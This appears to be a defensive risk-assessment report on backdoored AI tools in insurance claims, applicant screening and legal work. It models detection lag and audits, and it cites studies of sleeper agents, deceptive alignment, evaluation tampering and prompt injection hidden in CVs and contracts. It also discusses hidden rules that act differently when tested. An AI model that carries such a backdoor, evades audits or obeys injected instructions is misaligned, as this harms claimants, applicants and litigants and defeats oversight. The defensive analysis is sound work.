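In this example, the 50 insurers that share one tool pool their audit findings. Together they value 1,000,000 claims a day (*N*). The trigger appears in one claim in 100,000 (*q*). When it appears, the backdoor fires 90% of the time (*s*) and makes the tool undervalue the claim. Staff pay what the tool suggests in an assumed 60% of cases (*a*). The insurers audit 0.1% of claims (*f*), and checkers recognise half of the harmful valuations they see (*c*). An insurer can reopen a claim for 90 days after settling it (*W*). All 50 insurers withdraw the tool once a checker recognises a harmful valuation.

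1. The tool produces *Nqs* = 9 harmful valuations a day.
2. Staff act on 60% of them, so *Nqsa* = 5.4 claimants a day receive too little.
3. On average, 1/(*fc*) = 2,000 harmful valuations occur up to the first catch, which takes 2,000/9 ≈ 222 days.
4. By then the insurers have underpaid 5.4 × 222 ≈ 1,200 claimants.
5. For about 1,200 × e^(−90/222) ≈ 800 of them, the 90 days have already passed.

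The wait for the first catch is roughly exponential, so it has a 67% chance of exceeding 90 days. Because the audits are random, insurers that have caught nothing by day 90 can still expect to wait another 222 days. Another 5.4 underpayments pass the deadline on each of those days, or about 1,200 in total. The expected number is therefore 67% of 1,200, or about 800. Subtracting 90 days from 222 in the last step would give about 710, which is too low.

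In general:

- Harmful outputs acted on = *a*/(*fc*)
- Those too old to undo = *a*/(*fc*) × e^(−*WNqsfc*)

Outcomes vary widely around the averages. The insurers have a 33% chance of finding the backdoor within 90 days, when they can still correct every payment. They also have a 5% chance of underpaying more than about 3,600 people, at least 3,100 of whom would be too late to have their payments corrected.

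### Which single change helps most

The table changes one thing at a time and leaves everything else as in the example.

| Change | Claimants underpaid | Too late to correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 800 |
| Audit 1% of claims | 120 | 2 |
| Same number of checks, half of them on a group of 10,000 claims a day that includes the triggered ones | 24 | almost none |
| Checkers recognise every harmful valuation they see | 600 | 267 |
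| Staff act on 30% of valuations | 600 | 400 |
| Insurers can reopen claims for 180 days | 1,200 | 534 |
| Half as many claims a day | 1,200 | 980 |
| Withdrawal and correction start 30 days after the catch | 1,362 | 916 |
| Investigators need three examples to recognise the fault | 3,600 | 3,115 |

Auditing ten times as many claims cuts the number of underpaid claimants to a tenth and almost eliminates the permanent losses, because the average wait falls to 22 days and few waits exceed 90. This requires 9,000 extra checks a day. Choosing the right claims to audit works even better and requires no extra checks, but choosing a group that misses the triggered claims would double the expected number of underpaid claimants to 2,400.

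Halving the number of claims makes the permanent losses worse, because the same 2,000 harmful valuations take twice as long to occur and more of them pass the deadline. This holds only if the insurers keep the tool until someone catches the backdoor. If they would replace it after a year anyway, halving the claims reduces the number of underpaid claimants from about 970 to about 670. Over the same year, 50 insurers that shared no findings would underpay about 1,940 claimants, close to the number with no audits at all.

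The last row drops the optimistic assumption that investigators can recognise the fault from a single catch.

### Why the result is not a forecast

In his analysis of compromised agents, Matsuoka agrees that harm grows with the likelihood of activation, the authority available to the agent, the reliability of the harmful action, its spread, and the failure of detection or recovery. He does not multiply these factors because the available studies measured them on incompatible scales and in different environments. An assessor would make the mistake he describes by multiplying a firing rate from a laboratory model by a catch rate from a study of human reviewers in another field.

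The insurers' calculation avoids part of this objection, because every term is a count, a share or a time, and the insurers can take *N*, *f* and *W* from their own records. But they have to guess *q*, *s* and *c* for a backdoor that nobody has found. The catch rate is the most dangerous value to guess, because a harmful valuation that looks reasonable is harder for checkers to recognise and more likely to persuade staff. If checkers recognise 5% of harmful valuations instead of 50%, the expected number of underpaid claimants rises from 1,200 to 12,000. The calculation is therefore better for comparing measures than for predicting losses, and an assessor should repeat it with pessimistic values.

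### When an attacker chooses the moment

The calculation also assumes that the trigger appears at a steady rate. If an attacker can choose when to submit the trigger, *q* has no fixed value.

Analysts of terrorism have argued over the same problem. Several methods for protecting US infrastructure calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) warned that this could misdirect spending. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains why. An intelligent adversary looks for targets where vulnerability and consequences are both high, and changes plans when the defender protects them. The three terms therefore depend on each other, so multiplying them as if they were independent gives the wrong answer. The council advised the department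 to consider alternatives to fixed probabilities for an adversary's decisions.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which an attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from each plan to 200,000. A standard analysis predicts plan B, so the defender puts all the protection there. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it would not. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the protection saves 576,000. The defender's mistake is to rely on its own probabilities when the attacker will act on better information.

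Their other examples also apply fairly directly to backdoors. An attacker who knows how the defender ranks threats can avoid the top-ranked ones, so an insurer known to check only claims above $10,000 may receive fraudulent claims for $9,900. A patient attacker waits until success is likely, so the chance that someone acts on the output at that moment may be far above the 60% average.

Some experts still defend conventional probabilities when the attack scenario is narrow enough, and the National Research Council acknowledged that fully game-theoretic methods were not ready for realistically complex problems. Brown and Cox suggest a simpler rule for a defender who cannot know the attacker's probabilities, which is to choose the protection that minimizes the largest expected loss. For a backdoor, the assessor should therefore also estimate the loss from the worst single activation and from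 the worst set of simultaneous activations.

To estimate the harm from the worst single activation, suppose the hidden rule inflates a valuation and the tool can approve payments of up to $5 million without a second signature. One fraudulent claim could cost $5 million. By comparison, the 1,200 underpayments in the earlier example would total $2.4 million if they averaged $2,000 each. Random audits, though very effective in the table, hardly help here because they have only a 0.05% chance of catching a single harmful output, or 0.5% if the insurers audit ten times as many, and the money may be gone before an audit finds the problem. A lower payment limit helps much more, as does a second signature from someone with independent information about the claim.

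The worst simultaneous activation would occur if a date triggered the original backdoor in every claim. The tool would then produce 900,000 undervaluations a day, and checkers would catch one about every three minutes. If the insurers took four hours to withdraw the tool, they would already have underpaid 90,000 people. All of these payments would be recent enough to correct, but if staff could reopen 500 claims a day, they would reach only 45,000 before the 90 days were up, and the other half would be too late. Fast withdrawal and spare staff therefore matter more than additional audits.

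An assessor should not judge these worst cases by the harm that similar incidents have caused so far. Matsuoka describes how, in July 2025, an attacker inserted a destructive instruction into an official release of the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer, directing it to attack local files and cloud resources. Amazon's cloud division found that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running, so the incident caused no recorded damage.

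A low natural trigger rate can also stop being reassuring after deployment. Matsuoka points out that someone who didn't plant a backdoor may still activate it, because the trigger may leak or they may discover it. An assessment based on how often the trigger occurs by chance would then be out of date, even though neither the model nor the deployment had changed.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

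Engineers commonly rank possible failures using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways a product or process could fail, with the causes and effects of each. According to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), the concept dates from 1949 and first appeared in a US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals and makers of medical products now use it too.

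The team traditionally rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where a detection rating of 10 means existing checks are very unlikely to find the failure. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

The ratings are ranks, so their product is hard to interpret. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Quality Digest calls the multiplication invalid because it requires meaningful distances between the scores. Very different failures can also get the same product. In Barsalou's example, a threat to life that existing checks would probably catch (rated 10, 6 and 2) scores 120, the same as a barely noticeable fault that they would probably miss (rated 2, 6 and 10).

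In 2019 the North American and German car industry bodies replaced the product in their joint handbook with Action Priority, a table that gives most weight to severity and least to detection (AIAG, 2019). The table rates the life-threatening failure high and the barely noticeable one low. SAE International (2021) added the method to its standard, though Barsalou notes that its users may still choose the old number. Action Priority ranks how urgently a team should act and does not measure the level of risk.

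The new table can underrate backdoors. In Barsalou's account, a failure with a severity of 8 and the lowest occurrence rating gets low priority, however hard it is to detect. A team that has never seen a backdoor could easily give it that occurrence rating, and the table would then require no action.

Multiplication does not solve this either. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies a version of the method to deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. It rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low and the chance of detection as extremely low, and calls the resulting score extreme. On the usual scales of 1 to 10, the score would be roughly 10 × 2 × 10, or 200 out of 1,000, which is lower than the 216 for a failure rated 6 on all three. The conclusion may be right, but it comes from judgement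 about the severity rather than the arithmetic.

Some users still multiply the ratings but state the limits of the result. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on proton therapy for cancer, does this and describes the ratings as experts' ordinal scores, not measured risks.

For assessing a backdoor, FMEA's list of causes and controls is more useful than its scores. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI and includes adversarial conditions among the causes. The 2019 handbook and the SAE standard added a supplement on monitoring a product in use, which is more relevant to detection lag. But the three traditional ratings do not separately record how long an action stays reversible or how many organisations share the faulty part. Barsalou also reports the criticism that FMEA overlooks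 failures caused by several events together. Severe damage from a backdoor usually has several causes, such as a hidden rule combined with a broad permission and a backup that the same agent can delete.

### A scale for deception research

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, April 2026) proposes four levels of safeguards for research on deceptive systems, modelled on the biosafety levels used in biology laboratories. Assessors score a project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions: how many ethical principles misuse could violate, severity, reversibility, scale, and the vulnerability of the people affected. The highest score determines the level.

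Taking the highest score prevents a serious danger from being hidden by a low average. The study that discovered emergent misalignment scores 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2. The average is 2, but it belongs at level 3 because of the number of principles involved. But the rule discards information that a deployer would need. A system that scores 4 on one property gets the same level as a system that scores 4 on all five, although one change might be enough to make the first much safer.

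The reversibility score that Starace and colleagues give Hubinger's sleeper agents doesn't fit their own definition of reversibility, which is whether the harm from misuse can be undone, and at what cost. They score the sleeper agents 3, meaning difficult to reverse, because standard safety training failed to remove the backdoor. That reason concerns how hard it is to repair the model rather than the harm it did. They give the same kind of damage a 2 in the emergent misalignment study, where a model also wrote insecure code, because organisations could contain the resulting security breaches through ordinary incident response.

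The sleeper agents would stay at level 3 either way, since they also score 3 for scale and for the principles involved. Starace and colleagues suggest a similar distinction when they discuss a model that learned to tamper with its own evaluation. They write that a future version of the scoring system might separate permanent consequences from damage to the means of correction.

The scale is for classifying research. Its creators made all the published assessments, so it is unclear whether other assessors would agree on the scores.

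### An assessment sheet

The eight questions below apply to any system that advises or acts. A deployer is better off keeping the answers separate, in natural units such as days, dollars and people, than combining them into a score. The right-hand column gives the answers for the insurers, assuming the hidden rule can either lower or raise a valuation.

| Question | The insurers' answers |
|---|---|
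| 1. Who could notice the trigger, and who could make it appear? | Hardly anyone would notice a combination of facts. Anyone who files a claim could supply it. |
| 2. How often does an output become an action or decision without independent information? | In 60% of cases |
| 3. What is the worst single action the system can cause before anyone else must agree? | A payment of $5 million |
| 4. How long can someone undo a harmful action, and who bears the loss after that? | 90 days for an underpayment, then the claimant bears it. A fraudulent payment may be gone within hours, at the insurer's expense. |
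| 5. What independent evidence would reveal the harm, for how many cases, and how soon? | Audits of 0.1% of claims, and repair bills after about 90 days |
| 6. How quickly can the deployer withdraw the system, and can it trace past cases? | Four hours. It can trace cases if it kept the inputs and the model version. |
| 7. How many people and organisations depend on the same model, and do they share findings? | 50 insurers with a million claims a day, and they pool their audits |
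| 8. If every copy misbehaved at once, how many actions would take effect before withdrawal, and could staff correct them in time? | 90,000, of which staff could correct about half |

If an assessor does not know an answer, it is safest to record the worst one the deployer cannot rule out. For instance, a deployer that has never practised withdrawing its system should not record a withdrawal time of four hours.

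The assessor learns more by comparing the answers with one another. Here the repair bills arrive after about 90 days, just as the period for reopening a claim ends. If the insurers extended that period to 120 days, they would have about a month after each bill arrived to correct the underpayment, even if they had not found the trigger.

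## Hiring and applicant screening

Employers use AI screening tools to compare applications with a job description and then score, rank or reject them. A backdoor in such a tool could move an attacker's chosen candidate to the top of the list, or reject everyone with some harmless feature, such as a degree from one college. The employer has a fair chance of noticing an undeserved high ranking, because people interview the top candidates and later see how the new hire performs. Wrongful rejections are harder to notice because people rarely review applicants who were rejected or ranked low.

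The table applies the assessment sheet to an employer that turns down low-ranked applicants without reading their CVs.

| Question | Answer for applicant screening |
|---|---|
| 1. Who could notice the trigger, and who could make it appear? | Recruiters see a college or former employer without suspecting it. Any applicant can supply a trigger, and some will have it by chance. |
| 2. How often does an output become a decision without independent information? | Almost always for low-ranked applicants, less often for those who reach an interview |
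| 3. What is the worst single action? | Rejecting a suitable applicant, or putting an attacker's candidate forward for a sensitive post |
| 4. How long can someone undo it, and who bears the loss after that? | Until the employer fills the post, then the applicant bears it |
| 5. What independent evidence would reveal the harm? | Interviews and job performance for people the tool favours, almost nothing for those it rejects |
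| 6. How quickly can the employer withdraw the tool and trace past cases? | Within a day if recruiters can read applications themselves. Tracing requires stored CVs, scores and model versions. |
| 7. How many depend on the same model? | One vendor may screen for thousands of employers, who have little reason to compare rejections |
| 8. What if every copy misbehaved at once? | Employers could reconsider applicants for open posts, but not for those already filled |

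### Applicants write the input

Some applicants already put text in their CVs that people cannot see but screening software reads. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, were the first to measure this practice on a real recruitment platform, hireEZ. They searched 196,682 CVs, the oldest from 2019, and flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%. More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, rather than instructions. By the researchers' percentages, only about 140 CVs contained instructions for a model.

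In the collection that goes back to 2019, the share of flagged CVs stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% through 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned of the practice.

The 1% figure could be too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues call it a lower bound, but their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged CVs were false alarms. They also read 100 CVs that both detectors had passed. None contained hidden text, but a sample of that size can't rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of such CVs. All the CVs came from one company's systems, and the researchers did not test whether the hidden text changed any applicant's result.

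Prompt injection is not a backdoor, because it needs no hidden rule in the model. The hireEZ study shows only that applicants can and do put text in their applications that screening models read. Someone who knew a backdoor's trigger could deliver that trigger the same way.

How much an applicant gains from such text depends on how many others use it. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented CVs for an IT support job. When all ten candidates had the same experience and one CV included an extra sentence of praise, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up by an average of 4.2 places, out of a possible average of 4.5. GPT-4o-mini did so by only 0.6 places, or 2.4 if the sentence was a direct instruction. The advantage shrank as more candidates added the same text, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it was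 close to zero once about eight in ten had done so.

The experiment covered one job, two models and very short additions, so a real employer might see larger or smaller effects. But it suggests one advantage a backdoor could have over prompt injection for a dishonest applicant. Prompt injection becomes less useful as more applicants try it, while an applicant who keeps a trigger secret has no competitors using it. If the trigger leaked and many applicants used it, it would help each of them less and the employer could notice it more easily.

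Defences against manipulated CVs give limited protection. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 1,000 job postings and 1,000 professional profiles. Some types of manipulation succeeded more than 80% of the time. Two defences used together reduced attacks by 26.3%, but each one by itself increased false rejections of honest applicants by more than 10%. The defences also wouldn't catch a trigger such as a college or former employer, because those details belong in a CV.

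### What rejected applicants can find out

*Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in a federal court in California, shows how little rejected applicants can learn about the software that may have screened them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after employers using its recruitment platform rejected him more than 100 times. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application. The case concerns alleged bias, not a backdoor, and the court has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

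In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the claims of disparate impact to proceed. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Workday denies wrongdoing. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control of the process.

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to bring their age claims together. Workday had objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, because employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, which began in September 2020. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) calls that group size a rough estimate that ignores the limits on who can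 join. The 1.1 billion also includes rejections in which Workday's AI played no part, so it measures the platform's reach rather than any one model's.

The plaintiffs have since cited a Workday witness's more recent count, which Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives as more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Because most applications fail anyway, a rejection gives an applicant little reason to suspect a fault.

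Judge Lin ruled in 2026 that federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants (HR Dive), and in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal on the age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). She also let claims under California law proceed (MLex, *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims*, 2026). In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action.

On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the group. It also says the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the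 disputed AI features and from nearly 500 that had not.

If Workday is right about this, applicants cannot tell from the outcome whether a model assessed them. They would be even less likely to work out that the model had reacted to one line of their CV. Workday also says that the data exchanged in the case does not include applicants' ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age. According to Law360, the judge ruled on 1 June that lawyer-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs cannot use those tests either.

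The filings also show why a vendor's customer count overstates how many employers a backdoor could reach. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, but each chooses which features to switch on. Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. A backdoor in one feature would therefore reach only the employers that use that feature.

A rare fault could go unnoticed even in a feature that handled only a fraction of the platform's volume. Suppose a backdoored feature screened a tenth of the 2024 applications, spread evenly over 1,000 employers, and one application in 100,000 contained the trigger. The trigger would appear about 356 times a year, and about 70% of the employers would receive no application containing it.

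### New York City's bias audit

Under DCWP (2023), a rule from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity using the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The city sets no minimum ratio, but US federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

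Suppose a tool screens 50,000 applicants from each of two groups, and a backdoor makes it reject everyone in the second group who attended a certain college. This affects 100 people, 19 of whom the tool would otherwise have selected.

| | Without the backdoor | With the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from the first group | 10,000 (20%) | 10,000 (20%) |
| Selected from the second group | 9,500 (19%) | 9,481 (18.96%) |
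| Impact ratio | 0.950 | 0.948 |
| Selected from the 100 applicants who attended the college | 19 (19%) | 0 (0%) |

The tool rejects all 100 of those applicants, but the impact ratio falls by only 0.002 and stays far above 0.8. With groups of this size, chance alone typically moves the ratio by about 0.012, six times as much. To lower the ratio to 0.8, the backdoor would have to reject about 7,900 people in the second group, or everyone from 79 colleges of this size. If the 100 applicants came equally from both groups, the ratio would not change.

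More data would not solve this problem. Unlike a test that happens to contain no triggered cases, this audit includes all 19 wrongful rejections, but they are too few to noticeably change the average for a group of 50,000. The audit can still find broad differences between the groups it compares, as it was designed to do.

The same records would expose the backdoor if someone sorted them by college. If the normal selection rate is 19%, the chance that a tool selects none of 100 applicants is about one in 1.4 billion. An auditor could check 1,000 colleges with 100 applicants each, without guessing the right one in advance, and have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. A backdoor is harder to detect in smaller groups. If the trigger combined the college with a former employer and matched only ten applicants, the tool would select none of them about 12% of the time even without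 a backdoor.

Whether an audit detects a backdoor also depends on its data. Auditors normally use records of past decisions, but they may use test data if there are too few records for a statistically meaningful result. The published summary must then describe how the auditor obtained the test data, according to Mondaq. If the test data consists of invented applicants, it might never include the trigger. An annual audit can also come months after the employer has filled the post.

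### How employers could find wrongful rejections sooner

In hiring, the most important property is how long the backdoor goes undetected. A rejection is easy to reverse while the post is open, so an employer that found the backdoor within days could undo most of the damage. Detection takes a long time because applicants don't know why they were rejected, and employers never see how those applicants would have performed.

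There is a good case for ranking fan-out first instead. Losing one job may be a modest harm, but a person whose CV contains the trigger could be rejected by every employer that uses the same tool. The rejections continue only while the backdoor goes unnoticed, though, and employers could find it sooner by comparing their results.

Matched test applications can shorten the lag. The employer or vendor takes a CV that the tool reliably selects and submits copies that differ in a single fact. With 1,000 colleges and two copies for each, 2,000 applications give a 99% chance of exposing a backdoor that rejects applicants from one of those colleges 90% of the time. If the trigger also required one specific former employer out of 1,000, the same test would take two million applications. A vendor might be able to run that many on a private copy of the tool, but nobody could submit them through a live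 application page. The copies should also look like ordinary applications, because a hidden rule could behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's software did.

Employers can also have people review a sample of rejected CVs without seeing the tool's scores. In the audit example, the tool rejected about 80,500 applicants. If reviewers read 800 of these CVs at random and recognise half of the wrongful rejections they see, they have a 9% chance of catching any of the 19. If a separately trained model first picks out the 4,000 strongest rejected applicants, and these include the 19, reviewers who read 800 CVs at random from that group have an 86% chance of catching at least one.

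One wrongful rejection looks like an ordinary mistake, but the employer can use it to look for the trigger. Staff can resubmit that CV with one fact changed each time and see which changes reverse the result. This works even if the trigger is a combination of three facts, because changing any one of them switches the backdoor off. For a CV with 100 facts, staff would need to test 100 changes, a few times each if the backdoor fires unreliably, rather than every possible combination.

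To help applicants who were wrongly rejected, the employer has to review rejections before it fills the post. It could check a sample for each vacancy before making an offer, which would delay the offer by a few days. If it waits for the annual audit, it can apologise, pay compensation or invite the applicant to apply for another job, but somebody else will already have the original one.

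## Legal advice, litigation and courts

In law, the chance to reverse a mistake often ends on a date known in advance. A contract binds the parties once they sign it, a claim expires when its limitation period ends, and the losing side has a set number of days to appeal. If nobody notices a backdoor before that date, the harm can be permanent, even if someone later proves what happened.

The table applies the assessment sheet to three legal uses of AI. In each, a backdoor makes the tool overlook or distort something important.

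| Question | Contract review and advice | Preparing litigation | Assisting a judge or tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who could supply a trigger? | The other side, which writes many of the drafts | The other side, through its filings and the documents it hands over | Either party |
| 2. When does an output take effect without independent information? | When nobody else reads the contract in full | When lawyers rely on the tool's research or document search | When the judge relies on a summary instead of the filings |
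| 3. What is the worst single action? | The client signs away a valuable right | The client loses a good claim or defence | Someone goes to prison |
| 4. How long can someone undo it? | Until signature, then usually only if the other side agrees | Until the filing or appeal deadline | Until the appeal deadline, but nobody can give back time in custody |
| 5. What would reveal the harm? | Often nothing until a dispute | Checks by the opponent and the court, for some errors | The parties' reading of the decision, and appeals |
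| 6. Can anyone trace past cases? | Yes, if the firm kept the drafts and model versions | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, but reopening them takes a court order or a new law |
| 7. How many depend on one model? | Every client of every firm that uses it | The same | Possibly every court in a country |
| 8. What if every copy misbehaved at once? | Contracts signed that day would bind | Courts could extend some deadlines | Appeals could overwhelm the higher courts |

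Few experiments have directly tested backdoored legal AI systems. *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that poisoning 1% of the training data of a model that grades other models' answers tripled an attacker's score, but the experiment did not involve courts. The most useful evidence comes from how ordinary legal errors are discovered.

### Contract review and advice

A company that wants to trigger a backdoor in a customer's contract-review tool only has to send the customer a draft. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), who work for the contract-review company Ivo AI, studied the related problem of prompt injection in contracts in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*. They found few documented cases outside experiments. When they planted instructions for an AI reviewer in real contracts, none of the eleven specialised filters they tested was good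 enough to use. Two of the filters flagged every clean contract in a public collection of 510, while some others flagged almost nothing.

General-purpose language models did much better. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.8, raised no false alarms on the clean contracts and reliably distinguished the altered ones from the originals. But as with CVs, even a perfect filter of this kind would miss a trigger that was an ordinary clause or company name.

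Spot checks are also weak here because an attacker may need only one contract. If lawyers re-read 5% of contracts in full and notice half of the clauses the tool missed, a single compromised contract has a 97.5% chance of getting past them.

The other side has no reason to point out a clause that works in its favour. If the tool overlooks a term that makes the client liable for unlimited losses, the client may find out only when a dispute starts years later. By then, the time limit for suing the lawyers who approved the contract may have passed.

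Legal advice can be wrong even when its sources are real. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether they have 30 days to appeal a federal civil judgment in a case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs. An answer of 30 days can cite a real rule, but another part of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. That mistake only makes the person hurry. But someone in a private dispute who was wrongly told they had 60 days, and filed after day 30, would usually lose the right to appeal unless the court granted an extension.

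### How opponents and courts find invented cases

In litigation, the other side has a reason to look for mistakes. The best record of how well this scrutiny works concerns citations to cases that an AI system made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

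The quarterly numbers have started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found no steady improvement in earlier models. The share of false citations fell from about 25% in early versions of ChatGPT to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. All the models tested predate 2026, so both could be right. Some recent cases may also be missing from the database, which would make the decline look steeper than it is.

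Nobody seems to have measured how long invented cases usually go unnoticed, but individual disputes show a wide range. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the opposing lawyer found six invented cases in the opening brief. The lawyer who had cited them then filed more papers, bringing the total to 23. In a Minnesota case, *Nuvola v. Wright*, the judge discovered the invented cases only after the hearing, because the opposing lawyer had not looked up the citations.

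ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over custody of a dog in which nobody caught two invented cases until the appeal. One side's lawyer cited them in a letter. The other side's lawyer didn't notice they were invented and copied them into a proposed order, which the trial court adopted. The appeal court agreed that relying on them was an error but refused to correct it, because the man who appealed had lost the right to complain when his own lawyer submitted the order.

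Opponents have practical reasons not to check every citation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) notes that many citations support minor or uncontroversial points, and that clients pay for the time spent tracking them down. Courts are changing those incentives. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, describes a court that made one side pay for the other's work on its citation errors. In another case, a California appeal court refused to award legal fees to a party that had not noticed its opponent's invented cases.

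Opponents' checks on each other's filings can therefore greatly shorten the detection lag. Suppose opponents check half of all filings and recognise 80% of the invented cases in the ones they check. By the earlier audit formula, the first catch comes after an average of 1/(0.5 × 0.8), or 2.5, affected filings, compared with 2,000 harmful valuations for the insurers. The database contains only the cases that somebody caught, so it can't be used to confirm this figure.

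### Errors that an opponent has no reason to report

Anyone can discover that a case is invented by looking it up, but other mistakes take more work to find. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches common AI mistakes with the checks that catch them. The table below adds a last column showing whether the opponent would gain by pointing out the mistake.

| Mistake in a filing | What it takes to find it | Does the opponent gain by reporting it? |
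|---|---|---|
| An invented case | Looking up the citation | Yes |
| A real case that does not support the point | Reading the case | Yes |
| A case that a court has since overturned | A citator, which tracks what later courts did with a case | Yes |
| A strong argument left out | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | No |
| A point conceded needlessly | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | No |

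The last two mistakes are the most useful to someone who wants a backdoor to weaken the other side's case. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. US ethics rules require lawyers to disclose binding precedent that they know is directly against their client if the other side has missed it. That duty doesn't cover helping the opponent argue better or pointing out an important document that the opponent's search tool missed.

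Automated checks have the same gap. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 excerpts containing five kinds of citation error, all of them errors in what a filing says rather than what it omits. Their best system, which used GPT-5 with access to legal databases, caught 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Judging by its scores, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, even though about a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors. The system also found several citation errors in real briefs written before language models came into use, which apparently no one had noticed at the time.

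Frequent ordinary errors would also hide the errors a backdoor causes. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders said misleading summaries and misread cases were harder to spot than false citations.

### Assistance to judges and tribunals

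Judges have already relied on invented authorities. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State*. Charlotin's database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as the AI users in that case. In April a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award for relying on authorities that did not exist. In both cases, the authorities appeared in a document that the parties could read and check.

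A slanted summary of court filings is hard to catch because the parties may never see it. Suppose a tool condenses 400 pages of filings for a judge, and a backdoor makes it understate one side's evidence. If the judge relies on the summary, that side sees only a decision that gives its evidence little weight, which judges often do for good reasons. An appeal might not help, since appeal courts commonly defer to the trial judge on questions of fact.

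Courts could reduce this risk by showing AI summaries to both parties before the judge decides. The side disadvantaged by an unfair summary knows the evidence and has a strong reason to object. Sharing the summaries would add a step to each case and might reveal what the judge considers important, but it would let the parties challenge text they otherwise wouldn't see.

### The Post Office Horizon convictions

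The British Post Office scandal shows how slowly courts may undo harm when they presume that software is reliable. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, reported false shortfalls at local branches because the software was faulty, not because it had a backdoor. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who run local branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. There were only 90 such convictions in the previous 11 years, so the yearly rate rose more than sixfold. Someone comparing the cases could have noticed the increase, but each defendant faced the figures from one branch.

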